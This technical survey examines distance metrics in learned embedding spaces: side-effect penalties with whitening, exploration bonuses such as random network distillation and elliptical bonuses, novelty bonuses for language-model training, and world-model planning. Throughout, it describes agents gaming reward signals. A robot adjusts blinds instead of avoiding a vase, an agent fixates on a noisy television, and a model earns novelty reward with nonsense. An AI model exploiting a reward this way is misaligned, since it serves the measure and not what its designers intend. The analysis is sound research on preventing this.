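These tests check the order of sentence pairs, but a penalty also needs distances of a sensible size. The rank-based metric is also unsuitable as a training loss, because a small change to an embedding usually leaves the ranks unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero. A designer could still use it in a reward, which doesn't need a gradient. L1 distance works in both rewards and training losses.

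### A worked example

Suppose the encoder for a robot's camera produces 1,024 independent, normally distributed coordinates. One coordinate tracks the room's brightness and has a standard deviation of 50, and the other 1,023 each have a standard deviation of 1. The expected squared difference between two unrelated observations is 2 × 50² = 5,000 in the brightness coordinate and 2 in each of the others. The expected squared distance is therefore 5,000 + 2,046 = 7,046, and brightness accounts for 71 per cent of it.

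Suppose breaking the vase shifts one ordinary coordinate by three standard deviations. This increases the expected squared distance by 9, or 0.13 per cent. A shift of one standard deviation in brightness adds 2,500, about 278 times as much. If the room has grown darker or lighter since the start, the robot can lower its penalty far more by adjusting the blinds than by going round the vase. As before, changing λ cannot fix this.

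Whitening, the rescaling behind Mahalanobis distance, is the standard fix. It subtracts the mean μ from each embedding z and multiplies by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, giving w = Σ^(−1/2)(z − μ). Every direction then has a variance of 1, and no two coordinates are correlated. In this example, whitening just divides the brightness coordinate by 50.

| Distance | Share from brightness | Typical value | Added by the broken vase | Increase | Increase in standard deviations of the distance |
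|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 | 71% | 7,046 | 9 | 0.13% | 0.001 |
| L1 | 4.7% | 1,211 | 1.9 | 0.16% | 0.04 |
| Squared L2 after whitening | 0.1% | 2,048 | 9 | 0.44% | 0.1 |
| Squared L2 along the vase's own direction | 0% | 2 | 9 | 450% | 3.2 |

The last column compares the distance the vase adds with how much distances ordinarily vary between pairs of observations. By this standard, whitening makes the vase nearly 80 times easier to detect. But the vase still adds only a tenth of a standard deviation, because 1,023 irrelevant coordinates each contribute as much to the typical distance as the relevant one. Whitening stops brightness from dominating the distance, but the irrelevant coordinates still dilute the vase's effect, and this gets worse as the number of dimensions grows.

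A cap on distance can allow a large change in a single coordinate. With a cap at the typical squared distance of 7,046, one ordinary coordinate can move by 84 standard deviations if nothing else changes. With whitening and a cap of 2,048, it can still move by 45. A novelty bonus based on the raw distance would mostly reward the robot for changes in brightness. Elliptical bonuses, a family of exploration methods, rescale by the covariance for a similar reason.

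The example assumes that the rest of the scene has also changed, as it might over a working day. If the baseline is what the camera would show at the same moment had the robot done nothing, both images have the same brightness, and most of the other differences may cancel too. A good baseline can therefore reduce the need for a good metric, but the designer needs a model accurate enough to predict that baseline.

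Measuring along one chosen direction removes both dominance and dilution if the direction is right. In whitened space, the vase adds 9cos²θ to the squared difference along a direction at an angle θ to the correct one, which is 2.25 at 60 degrees. Along a random direction, it adds about 0.009 on average. Without whitening, small errors can do more harm. If the chosen direction tilts 5 degrees towards brightness, the typical squared difference along it rises from 2 to 40, while the vase still adds about 9.

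Designers often find such a direction by fitting a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes embeddings as input. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that common ways of fitting a probe favour high-variance directions, even when these only happen to correlate with the right answer in the training data. A probe for broken vases might rely on brightness if most of the breakages in its training data happened at night. Whitening the embeddings before fitting made probes more robust on the paper's benchmarks, and the researchers did not need to know which feature was misleading.

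Penalising movement along a single direction also brings back the problem of needing an endless list of things to protect. If the directions for the vase and the wall are perpendicular, a penalty along the vase's direction is zero when the wall is damaged. Despite this limitation, some methods for fine-tuning language models penalise movement along a direction linked to safety.

### The costs of whitening

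Whitening requires an estimate of the covariance matrix, which for 1,024 dimensions contains 524,800 separate numbers. An estimate from n examples has non-zero variance in at most n − 1 independent directions, so with 500 examples the estimated variance is zero in more than half of the space, and the matrix can't be inverted. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports that a Mahalanobis test for unfamiliar user requests performed poorly when the covariance came from only 60 examples.

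The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves the estimated variances towards less extreme values. The simplest form adds a small constant to each variance. Without shrinkage, whitening multiplies a direction with a variance of 0.0001 by 100. Adding 0.01 to every variance cuts that factor to about 10 and hardly affects a direction whose variance is 1. Holstege and colleagues use a more refined method that keeps the estimated directions and corrects each variance separately.

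A simpler option is to standardise, which means dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation and ignoring the correlations. This needs 1,024 numbers instead of 524,800. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues compared the two on a real robotic crane in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026). Their system predicts the crane's movements with a world model and also estimates a latent that describes its motors. It raises an alarm if the prediction errors or the latent are too far from their values in normal operation. They tested it on 240 runs, 160 of which included a collision or a weakened motor.

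| Distance from normal operation | Average precision, motion capture | Average precision, cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| L1 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| L2 after standardising | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.92 | 0.77 |

A perfect detector has an average precision of 1, and random alarms scored 0.17. Nearly all the improvement came from scaling each coordinate, and the further gain from using the full covariance was no larger than the variation between trials. This evidence comes from one machine, but when Timkey and van Schijndel compared ways to repair word embeddings, standardising best matched human judgements of similarity. However, it cannot remove a dominant direction spread over many coordinates, because each of those coordinates may have an ordinary variance.

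Even with a perfect covariance matrix, whitening amplifies directions in which the embeddings hardly vary. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) measured this in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, using six image encoders and 5,000 photographs. The leading directions supplied 66 to 69 per cent of an embedding's squared length before whitening, but only 9 to 27 per cent afterwards. Most of the squared length then came from directions that the encoder treats as noise.

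The whitened length was still a good guide to how unusual a photograph was, with a correlation of 0.80 with a separate estimate. But a threshold has to be set from observed distances, because the lengths varied about six to seven and a half times as much as they would if the whitened embeddings followed a normal distribution. If a designer used a normal distribution to calculate the distance that only one input in a thousand should exceed, the false-alarm rate would be wrong by orders of magnitude.

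### Are low-variance directions noise?

Whether this amplification helps a penalty depends on what the low-variance directions contain. *ReMaD* (2026) treats the smallest as noise and discards them, keeping only enough directions to cover 95 per cent of the variance. This may lose useful information. In an experiment in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), a classifier that used the nine leading directions of an image network was right 94.1 per cent of the time, and one that used the other 503 was right only 20.5 per cent. Yet unfamiliar and deliberately manipulated images varied more than normal ones in those 503 directions, which helped to detect them. That is useful for a penalty on rare damage, but the penalty may be as large for a harmless new chair as for a broken vase, because the two may be equally unusual.

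Language models offer some evidence that meaning lies in low-variance directions too. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) took pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as verb tense, and averaged the differences between their internal vectors to get a direction for each of 27 concepts. They compared these directions with the principal directions of the unembeddings, the vectors a model uses to score possible next words. In all 17 models they tested, the concepts lay mostly among the low-variance directions. If that also holds for the concepts a designer cares about, a plain Euclidean penalty will give them little weight, as it did with the vase.

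Even a random direction lies mostly among the low-variance directions, because there are so many of them. In 13 of the 17 models, the concept directions lay more among them than matched random directions did. These variances are those of the unembeddings, whereas a penalty on internal vectors depends on how those vectors vary. The concepts were also properties of single words, so the result may not extend to concepts like honesty.

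Acharya and colleagues tested the causal inner product of Park and colleagues, which whitens with the covariance of the unembeddings. When they used it to carry concept directions from one language to another, it beat a simpler method in 50.3 per cent of cases. A fake covariance matrix with the same variances but random directions beat the same method in 51.0 per cent. They found no benefit from using the theory's particular directions, at least for this task.

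Removing the dominant directions may also fail to make a distance track a model's behaviour. *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied a method that trains a small language model, the student, by pulling its internal vectors towards those of a larger teacher. The student's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 25 to 46 per cent in ten training steps and then fell to 11 per cent, while its measured similarity to the teacher kept improving. A few coordinates with very large values had inflated that similarity. Leaving them out of the calculation at the first training step lowered the cosine similarity from 0.88 to 0.29.

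Yang and colleagues left those coordinates out of the loss and trained the student again, but it scored even lower, at 5.6 per cent. Pairing the layers of the two models by similarity rather than by depth did not prevent the collapse either. The student kept its ability only when they added a loss on the words it predicted. It then scored 53.7 per cent, about the same as with that loss alone.

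## What have exploration bonuses shown about distances in learned spaces?

An agent whose novelty bonus is a distance in a latent space searches for large distances. If the encoder places two views of the same wall far apart, someone checking a few hundred pairs of images might miss the error, but an agent that takes millions of steps will probably find the wall and keep looking at it because that raises its reward. This makes exploration a demanding test of a latent space, and failures are easy to recognise because the agent stops exploring.

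Exploration bonuses mostly test for distances that are too large, because a novelty bonus leads the agent to them. A side-effect penalty instead gives the agent a reason to exploit distances that are too small, such as when breaking a vase barely changes the embedding. During exploration, the only sign of a distance that is too small is that the agent doesn't visit a place, which is much harder to notice.

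### The noisy television

Many novelty bonuses use prediction error. A network predicts the agent's next observation from its current observation and action, and the agent's reward is the squared error of that prediction. In an unfamiliar corridor, the predictions are poor and the reward is high. After enough visits, the network predicts the corridor well, the reward falls, and the agent gets more reward by moving on.

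One of the rooms might contain a television showing random static, with 1,000 pixels that are each black (0) or white (1) with equal probability at every step. The best prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per pixel and 250 for the screen. Training cannot reduce this error. If an unfamiliar corridor gives a bonus of 100 on the first visit and almost nothing after the fiftieth, the agent earns the most by watching the television for the rest of its training.

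Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the more ordinary example of leaves moving in a breeze in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that the same thing happens even without randomness if the network is too weak to predict the scene, or if the agent sees too little of it. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested rewarding the agent for the fall in the error instead of the error itself, since the error on static never falls. Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to measure that fall, so they looked for a better space to make the predictions in.

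### Encoding what the agent can affect

Pathak and colleagues divide the causes of change in an image into things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it (such as another driver's car), and things that do neither, such as the leaves. They wanted an encoder that keeps the first two and drops the leaves. They trained one by inverse dynamics: a network receives the embeddings of two successive observations, φ(s_t) and φ(s_{t+1}), and has to work out which action the agent took between them. The leaves are no help with this, so training gives the encoder no reason to represent them. A second network, f, predicts the next embedding, and the bonus is

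r_int = (η/2)·‖f(φ(s_t), a_t) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²,

where a_t is the action and η sets the scale. The bonus is thus a squared L2 distance between a predicted embedding and the actual one.

They tested it in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, where the only task reward was for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps away, it found the vest with a bonus computed on either pixels or inverse-dynamics embeddings, but never without a bonus. When the researchers replaced 40 per cent of every image with white noise, the agent with the inverse-dynamics bonus still achieved a perfect score, while the agent with the pixel bonus did far worse. With a start 350 steps away and no noise, the pixel bonus never worked and the inverse-dynamics bonus worked in two out of three runs.

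The noise in this test was the easiest kind to ignore, because the agent's actions didn't affect it. The training objective also falls short of the stated aim. Another driver's car matters a great deal to a self-driving agent, but unless the car's movement reveals which action the agent took, the objective does no more to make the encoder represent the car than it does for the leaves.

### Four feature spaces compared

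Burda and colleagues compared feature spaces across 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, mostly with agents that received no reward except the bonus. They wanted a space to be compact, with few dimensions and little irrelevant detail, and sufficient, so that it retains everything important. They also wanted it to be stable, so that an observation's embedding stays the same during training. Otherwise, the bonus can change even when the agent has discovered nothing.

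| Feature space | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random network, never trained | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Variational autoencoder (trained to reconstruct the image) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inverse dynamics | No | Yes | Maybe |

No space is certain to have all three, so the researchers compared them experimentally. Pixels did badly everywhere. The autoencoder was somewhat unstable and never did better than the best of the others. The untrained random network did surprisingly well. Agents that used it scored higher than an agent acting at random in 70 per cent of the Atari games, compared with 75 per cent for inverse dynamics. Inverse dynamics beat the random network in 55 per cent of the games, or about 26 games to 22, a split that chance could easily produce.

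These are game scores, which the agents never received as rewards in training. Burda and colleagues suggest that novelty and score go together because game designers place points along the way to new places. A high score is therefore only indirect evidence of a good space. Super Mario Bros. allowed a more direct comparison. After training on one level, agents with either kind of embedding learned a second level faster if it had the same daytime colours. On a level with night-time colours, only the inverse-dynamics embeddings still helped. Nothing makes an untrained network's embeddings less sensitive to a change of palette than to a change of layout.

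The researchers also put a noisy television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning with either kind of embedding, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal. The inverse-dynamics encoder had ignored the static, but to infer that the agent has just changed the channel, a network has to detect that the picture has changed. Training therefore encourages the encoder to represent the screen, and because the new picture is random, the prediction error stays high. Inverse dynamics removes what the agent can't affect, but it leaves in random events that the agent triggers.

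### Predicting a fixed random network

Random network distillation, introduced in 2018, computes its bonus without predicting future states. It uses two networks of the same design, as Toquebiau, Benamar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The target network g has random weights that never change. The predictor ĝ learns to match g's output on the states the agent visits, and the bonus for a state s is ‖ĝ(s) − g(s)‖. The predictor should be accurate on states similar to those it has trained on and inaccurate elsewhere.

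Because g always gives the same output for the same picture, the predictor's target is deterministic. If the television has thirty channels, each showing one fixed picture, the error on all thirty should fall once the agent has seen them often enough. With static, the same pattern almost never appears twice, so the bonus depends on whether the predictor generalises from one pattern to the next.

Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, built an environment to test this. The Random Disco Maze is a grid of 21 by 21 squares, and at every step each piece of wall takes one of five colours at random. With 200 pieces of wall, there would be about 10^140 possible colourings. An agent trained with random network distillation learned to avoid the walls, because touching one ended the episode. But it didn't explore, because it could see new colours each time by stepping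 back and forth between two squares.

### A memory of the current episode

The agent in *Never Give Up* explored the same mazes thoroughly. It went as far as it could along each branch, then backtracked, sometimes by dozens of steps, to the next unexplored one. Its bonus comes from a memory of embeddings that starts empty in each episode. At every step the agent compares the present embedding φ(x) with its k nearest neighbours in the memory, φ₁, …, φ_k, and receives

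r = 1 / (√(K₁ + … + K_k) + c), with Kᵢ = ε / (dᵢ²/d_m² + ε).

Here dᵢ is the Euclidean distance to the i-th neighbour, d_m² is a running average of the squared distance to the k-th neighbour, and c and ε are both 0.001. Each Kᵢ measures similarity and equals 1 for an exact match. The sum of the Kᵢ roughly counts earlier visits, so the bonus falls as one over the square root of that count, as it does in older methods that count visits exactly.

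The bonus is about 9.9 when all ten neighbours are at the typical distance d_m. It falls to 3.2 if one of them is ten times closer, and to 1.0 if one is identical. Dividing by d_m² makes the bonus independent of the overall scale of the embeddings, but stretching a single axis still changes which neighbours are nearest.

Good exploration depended on the encoder as well as the memory. In the Disco Maze, the same memory failed with an untrained random encoder because the changing colours altered the embeddings. It worked with an inverse-dynamics encoder, which is trained to predict the agent's actions, because the colours changed regardless of those actions and so didn't help predict them.

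The full method multiplies this bonus by a factor between 1 and 5, which is based on random network distillation and is larger for observations that are rare across all episodes. With a single exploration policy, the factor raised the average score on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from 3,000 to 8,700. On *Pitfall!* the average was higher without it, at 15,200 compared with 9,400. The scores came from three runs and varied a great deal, so the difference on *Pitfall!* may be due to chance. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues offer some possible explanations, including the game's on-screen timer, which makes familiar rooms look new at every moment.

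### The elliptical bonus

A method from 2022 called E3B (exploration via elliptical episodic bonuses) replaces the nearest neighbours with a covariance-like matrix. It also takes its embeddings from inverse dynamics. The bonus is

b = φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, with Σ = φ₁φ₁ᵀ + … + φₙφₙᵀ + κI,

where φ is the present embedding, φ₁, …, φₙ are the earlier ones in the episode, I is the identity matrix and κ is a small positive number that makes Σ invertible. Toquebiau and colleagues describe this as fitting an ellipse to the states visited so far and rewarding the agent for its position relative to that ellipse.

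The formula is close to a squared Mahalanobis distance, but it doesn't subtract the mean, and Σ is a sum instead of an average. Σ therefore grows during the episode, which shrinks the bonus. If the agent has visited one state n times and the state's embedding has length 1, the bonus for another visit is 1/(n + κ), or roughly one divided by the number of visits.

Like the causal inner product, this bonus is largely unaffected when an invertible matrix stretches or mixes the axes. Any change in the bonus comes from the small term κI. Nonlinear changes of coordinates can still alter the bonus.

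Suppose a robot's embedding has uncorrelated coordinates that average zero. Over 100 steps, the brightness coordinate has had a standard deviation of 50 and another coordinate a standard deviation of 1. A typical value in either one adds about 0.01 to the bonus, so brightness no longer dominates. A third coordinate has stayed at 0 because the vase has been whole throughout, and it jumps to 3 when the vase breaks. With κ = 0.1, this adds 9/0.1 = 90 to the bonus, 9,000 times as much as a typical value in either of the other two. The bonus therefore encourages the robot to break the vase, although the same formula used as a penalty would strongly discourage it. The formula would also give a large bonus for meaningless flicker in a direction that had hardly varied before, a weakness it shares with whitening.

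Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested E3B with ten runs per condition. In one environment, the agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so an agent that remembers its mistakes can succeed. They varied the reward and the network's type of memory. RetNet and GRU are two designs that carry information from earlier steps. The numbers are success rates without and with the bonus.

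| Task reward | RetNet | GRU | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for reaching the goal | 0.16 → 0.56 | 0.14 → 0.18 | 0.06 → 0.00 |
| The same, with a small cost for each step off the path | 0.00 → 0.55 | 0.00 → 0.17 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Extra reward for each step forward along the path | 0.75 → 0.61 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.05 → 0.01 |

On a grid like this, the bonus nearly amounts to counting visits to each square, so the latent space is close to ideal. Yet the same bonus more than tripled one success rate and lowered others. It had almost no effect in another task, where the agent had no influence over what it saw. An agent's score with a novelty bonus is therefore only weak evidence of whether the embedding space is sound.

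### Temporal distance as novelty

The memory lookup in *Never Give Up* uses Euclidean distance, but a designer could instead reward the agent for the number of steps between its current state and the nearest state in memory. In a maze, two squares on opposite sides of a wall would then count as far apart if the way round is long, even if they look alike.

In the Random Disco Maze, the result would depend heavily on how the designer defines temporal distance. Steccanella and colleagues define it as the smallest number of actions between two observations. Any colouring can follow any other, so this number depends on the squares and hardly at all on the colours. For example, an agent can leave a square and return in two moves, and the colours could by chance be anything when it arrives. If distance were instead the expected number of steps, almost every observation would be very far from every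 other, because an agent would have to wander for an extremely long time before one exact colouring came up again. The bonus would then fail as random features did.

A network also has to learn either distance from a limited number of journeys, in which no colouring will occur twice. It can learn the smaller distance only by treating different colourings as equivalent, which again depends on the encoder.

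### Bisimulation metrics

Bisimulation metrics define distance by what a state leads to. Two states are close if they bring similar rewards now and lead to states that are themselves close. For a fixed policy, the distance satisfies

d(s, s′) = c_R·|r(s) − r(s′)| + c_T·W(P(s), P(s′)),

where r is the expected reward, P(s) is the distribution of the next state, and c_R and c_T are weights, with c_T below 1. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance, measured by d itself, over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If nothing is random, W is simply the distance between the two next states. With c_R = 1 and c_T = 0.9, two states whose futures are identical except for one reward of 1, ten steps ahead, are 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35 apart.

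Static on a television has no effect on later rewards, so it adds nothing to this distance. For the same reason, the metric is a poor basis for a side-effect penalty. If the task rewards only moving a box, and the vase never gets in the way, the distance between a room with a broken vase and a room with a whole one is zero.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, use the bisimulation metric both to train an encoder and to calculate a bonus. Exploration matters most when rewards are rare, but the metric depends on differences in reward. No distance can exceed c_R/(1 − c_T) times the largest such difference, so until the agent finds a reward, all distances are zero and the latent space collapses. The researchers therefore replace the actual reward with a random sample from a predicted distribution, whose standard deviation σ they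 keep above a minimum. Two independent samples from the same normal distribution differ by about 1.13σ on average, which keeps the distances above zero. But where no state has any reward, the reward part of the distance comes from the predictor's uncertainty, which may be unrelated to the task.

They also decided against using the distance itself as a reward, because it does not reliably reflect meaningful novelty and could encourage merely local movement. Suppose the reference point is the average of recent experience, one room is at distance 1 from it and another is at distance 3. If the agent received the distance at every step, it could stand still in the second room and collect 3 each time. Liang and colleagues use the change in distance instead:

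F = γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t),

where Φ(s) is the distance from s to the reference point and γ, slightly below 1, is the factor by which later rewards count for less. Entering the far room now gives about +2 and leaving it about −2, so walking back and forth gains nothing. This is called potential-based shaping. A known theorem guarantees that it leaves the best policy for the original task unchanged, which neither E3B nor most other novelty bonuses can promise. The theorem treats Φ as a fixed function of the state. The version in the paper also depends on the action, a sampled reward and an average that changes with each batch of data, so the guarantee is at best approximate.

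In simulated robot-arm tasks learned from images, the method outperformed every alternative the researchers tried, with best success rates of 87.9 and 98.4 per cent on two of the harder tasks. The new encoder also improved two older exploration methods, including that of Pathak and colleagues. This is fairly good evidence that the learned space matters separately from the bonus formula, although each experiment had only three runs.

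They also tested exploration without any task reward, in mazes where the agent received its position directly and so needed no encoder. In one maze the agent covered 87 per cent of the area, compared with 71 for the best alternative, 54 for the inverse-dynamics bonus and 42 for random network distillation. In the hardest maze it covered 47 per cent, only one point more than the best alternative.

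The cause of the gains in the mazes is unclear. With no task reward, every policy is equally good, and according to the theorem, adding the bonus should not change that. The extra exploration must therefore come from something the theorem leaves out, such as the shifting reference point or the networks' changes during training. Because there was no task, these results give no evidence that the distances track what matters for one.

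### Novelty without information

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) bears on whether a perfect representation would solve the problem, because it examines agents that maximise various bonuses exactly, with correct probabilities and no learned encoder. In its main example, a machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays off. Play mode keeps the display on and responds to button presses with digits and random colours, but does not reveal whether the alarm will ring. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

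The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so after inspecting, it could simulate everything it would have seen in play mode. An agent that chose to play can't simulate what inspection would have shown, because the alarm may still ring later, however long it has been silent. Inspection is therefore the better exploration by the paper's standard, which compares policies by whether the data from one could be used to reproduce the data from another.

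Several well-known bonuses favour play. A bonus for rarely seen observations favours it over any period of at least 64 steps, and a bonus for surprising observations favours it however heavily the agent discounts the future. Empowerment, which rewards influence over future observations, also favours play because the buttons keep working. The colours are a small example of the noisy-television problem, which the encoder does not cause here.

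An agent rewarded for information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about how the world works, chooses to inspect if it discounts the future at all. With no discounting, it earns 2 bits in total either way and has no preference. Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain always favours the better explorer if there are finitely many possible worlds, each with nonzero probability.

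The metric also matters when the distances are between an agent's beliefs. In a second example, four unknown bits describe sixteen equally likely worlds. One option reveals all four bits at once, and the other reveals three bits one at a time and never the fourth. If the reward at each step is the L1 distance between the old probabilities and the new ones, learning everything at once earns 15/16 + 15 × 1/16 = 1.875. Learning one bit halves the number of possible worlds, which always earns 1, so three bits earn 3. The agent therefore prefers to learn less. If the reward is instead the sum of the squared differences, all four bits earn 0.94 and three bits earn 0.44, so the agent prefers to learn everything.

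This result concerns the best policies for each bonus, not what agents learn in practice, and calculating information gain requires a list of possible worlds and their probabilities. But it means that improving the encoder can't fully solve the problem, since an agent may receive large distance bonuses without learning much.

### Novelty bonuses for language models

In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) used novelty bonuses to train language models on mathematics. In this kind of training, the model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and an algorithm makes the successful solutions more likely. The model can therefore learn only from solutions it tries, and a bonus for unusual ones might lead it to try a wider range.

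The researchers found that giving the bonus for every solution made training unstable, because the model could earn reward with novel nonsense, much as an agent rewarded for novelty can earn it by watching television static. They therefore gave the bonus only for correct solutions. They also trained two copies of the model, an explorer and a student. The explorer received the bonus. The student learned from a selection of the explorer's correct solutions and then trained on correctness alone.

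An experiment with the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B compared three bonuses against a baseline of DAPO, a standard training algorithm, without any bonus. Random network distillation used the model's internal vectors from three middle layers. The elliptical bonus was the square root of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, computed on vectors from the final layer. The nearest-neighbour bonus was the average cosine distance, using the same final-layer vectors, to the 16 closest of the last 4,096 correct solutions.

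| Training | Mean score on five benchmarks | Score on AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45.63 | 37.66 |
| Baseline, four times the steps | 47.28 | 41.96 |
| Explorer and student, nearest-neighbour cosine | 47.37 | 43.75 |
| Explorer and student, elliptical | 48.06 | 44.79 |
| Explorer and student, random network distillation | 48.93 | 46.25 |

These differences may not be large enough to rank the metrics. The best bonus scores 0.87 points above the elliptical one and 1.56 above the nearest-neighbour one, and the comparison has no error bars. The models answered each problem 64 times, so the randomness of those answers gives the difference between two mean scores a standard error of at most about 0.6 points. That could easily account for the smaller gap, but less easily for the larger one. The three bonuses come in the same order on all five benchmarks, but each bonus's five scores come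 from a single trained model, so one lucky training run could raise them all. Nobody has measured how much the scores would differ in a second run.

More runs would not settle the matter, because the comparison changes more than the metric. Only random network distillation used the middle layers, which Punjwani and Goldblum had already found to give a cleaner signal than the last layer alone. They also chose the bonus weight, 0.5, using random network distillation and applied it to the other two, although the three bonuses have different scales. If final-layer vectors all point in much the same direction, as in GPT-2, both their cosine distances and their elliptical bonuses soon become tiny. After 1,000 solutions with the same direction, the elliptical bonus would be about 0.03. The other two bonuses may therefore have rewarded exploration less, even at the same weight.

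The comparison with the baseline is somewhat stronger, since all three bonuses beat it by 1.74 to 3.30 points, but more than half of each gain comes from AIME 2026, a competition with only 30 problems. The nearest-neighbour version reached about the same score as the longer baseline with a quarter of the training steps, though its lead of 0.09 points is too small to mean anything.

The choice of which model received the bonus had a larger effect. When the target model received the random-network bonus directly, its mean score was 45.08, slightly below the baseline and 3.85 points below the student trained from a separate explorer. In two other models, the direct bonus lowered scores by about 0.4 points, while the separate explorer raised them by 2.1 and 2.5. Filtering the explorer's solutions before the student learns from them probably matters, because on one benchmark the student's advantage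 over the baseline disappeared without it. The explorer can be rewarded for meaningless distances, but filtering keeps much of what it finds there out of the student's training.

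## Do distances in a world model show how far away a goal is?

Exploration mainly reveals distances that are too large. Planning is a stricter test, because a planner ranks possible futures by their distance to a goal and can fail if the ranking is wrong. In a simulated maze, researchers can also calculate the true distance and compare it with the learned one.

### Planning towards a picture

The designer supplies a picture of the outcome they want, such as a block in a certain position. The encoder turns this picture into a goal latent z_g and the camera's current image into a starting latent. The planner then samples sequences of actions and, for each one, applies the world model's predictor repeatedly to get a predicted final latent ẑ. The cost of a sequence is

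C = ‖ẑ − z_g‖²,

the squared Euclidean (L2) distance to the goal latent. The robot carries out the cheapest sequence it has found, takes a new picture and plans again.

The usual search procedure is the cross-entropy method (CEM). It typically samples 300 sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest cost, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. In most experiments below, a sequence covers 25 steps. If the goal is 100 steps away, no sequence reaches it, so the planner uses the cost to rank places that are all far from the goal.

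Much of the recent evidence concerns one world model, which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained on recorded images and actions without any rewards. Its encoder turns an image into 192 numbers. The encoder and predictor learn together by minimising

‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ·SIGReg(Z).

The first term is the prediction error, and the second keeps the embeddings spread out. SIGReg projects a batch of embeddings, Z, onto 1,024 random directions and measures how much their distribution along each direction differs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Training therefore pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic distribution, which has the same variance in every direction. Neither term depends on how many steps separate two states.

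Maes and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with two other planners that use latent distance. PLDM, like LeWorldModel, trains its encoder and predictor together, but its loss has seven terms. DINO-WM trains only the predictor and uses DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on about 124 million images, without changing it. The four simulated tasks were TwoRoom, where a dot moves between two rooms through a doorway; Reacher, where an arm with two joints moves to a given pose; Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube; and Push-T, where a disc pushes a T-shaped block into place. With goals 25 steps away, LeWorldModel did best of the three on Reacher and Push-T. It did worst in TwoRoom, although an image there depends only on the dot's two coordinates.

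### False basins

You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, looked for the reason. In TwoRoom, their own trained copy of LeWorldModel reached 91 per cent of goals 25 steps away, 66 per cent at 50 steps and 27 per cent at 75. In every failure they examined, the dot got stuck far from the goal. They therefore placed the dot at each of 1,882 free positions, encoded the picture and calculated its L2 cost.

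For one goal, they compared this cost with the length of the shortest walkable path. The rank correlation between the two was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over the whole map. The cost formed a basin around the goal, as it should, but it also formed false basins elsewhere, where it was lower than in the surrounding area. One run ended 83 pixels from the goal, at a position whose cost was among the lowest 3 per cent on the map.

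The figure of −0.17 is for a single goal. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, measured many more cases, 7,140 pairs of positions in another copy of LeWorldModel, and found a rank correlation of 0.45.

| True distance between two positions | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
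| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The latent distance rises quickly as the goal gets further away, levels off and then falls slightly, so a planner far from the goal can reduce the latent distance by moving even further away. This seems to happen in practice. With goals 100 steps away, this copy failed in 37 of 50 runs, and in 26 of those it ended further from the goal than it began. Poor predictions were not the main cause, since even 75 steps ahead the predictor's error was only 19 per cent of the error from assuming that nothing had moved.

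### Even variance is not enough

Two unrelated embeddings drawn from a distribution with a variance of 1 in each of 192 directions have an expected squared distance of 2 × 192 = 384, which corresponds to a distance of about 19.6. The distances in the table level off near this value, so beyond a certain range, two positions in the maze are about as far apart in the latent space as two unrelated embeddings.

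Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, give a more general account. They write the average squared distance between two states k steps apart as

D(k) = B(k) − 2q(k),

where B depends on the mean and variance of each state's embedding, and q measures how the two embeddings vary together. In two LeWorldModel environments, B hardly changed with k, and q changed less and less as k grew. States at slightly different distances from a remote goal therefore had almost the same average cost.

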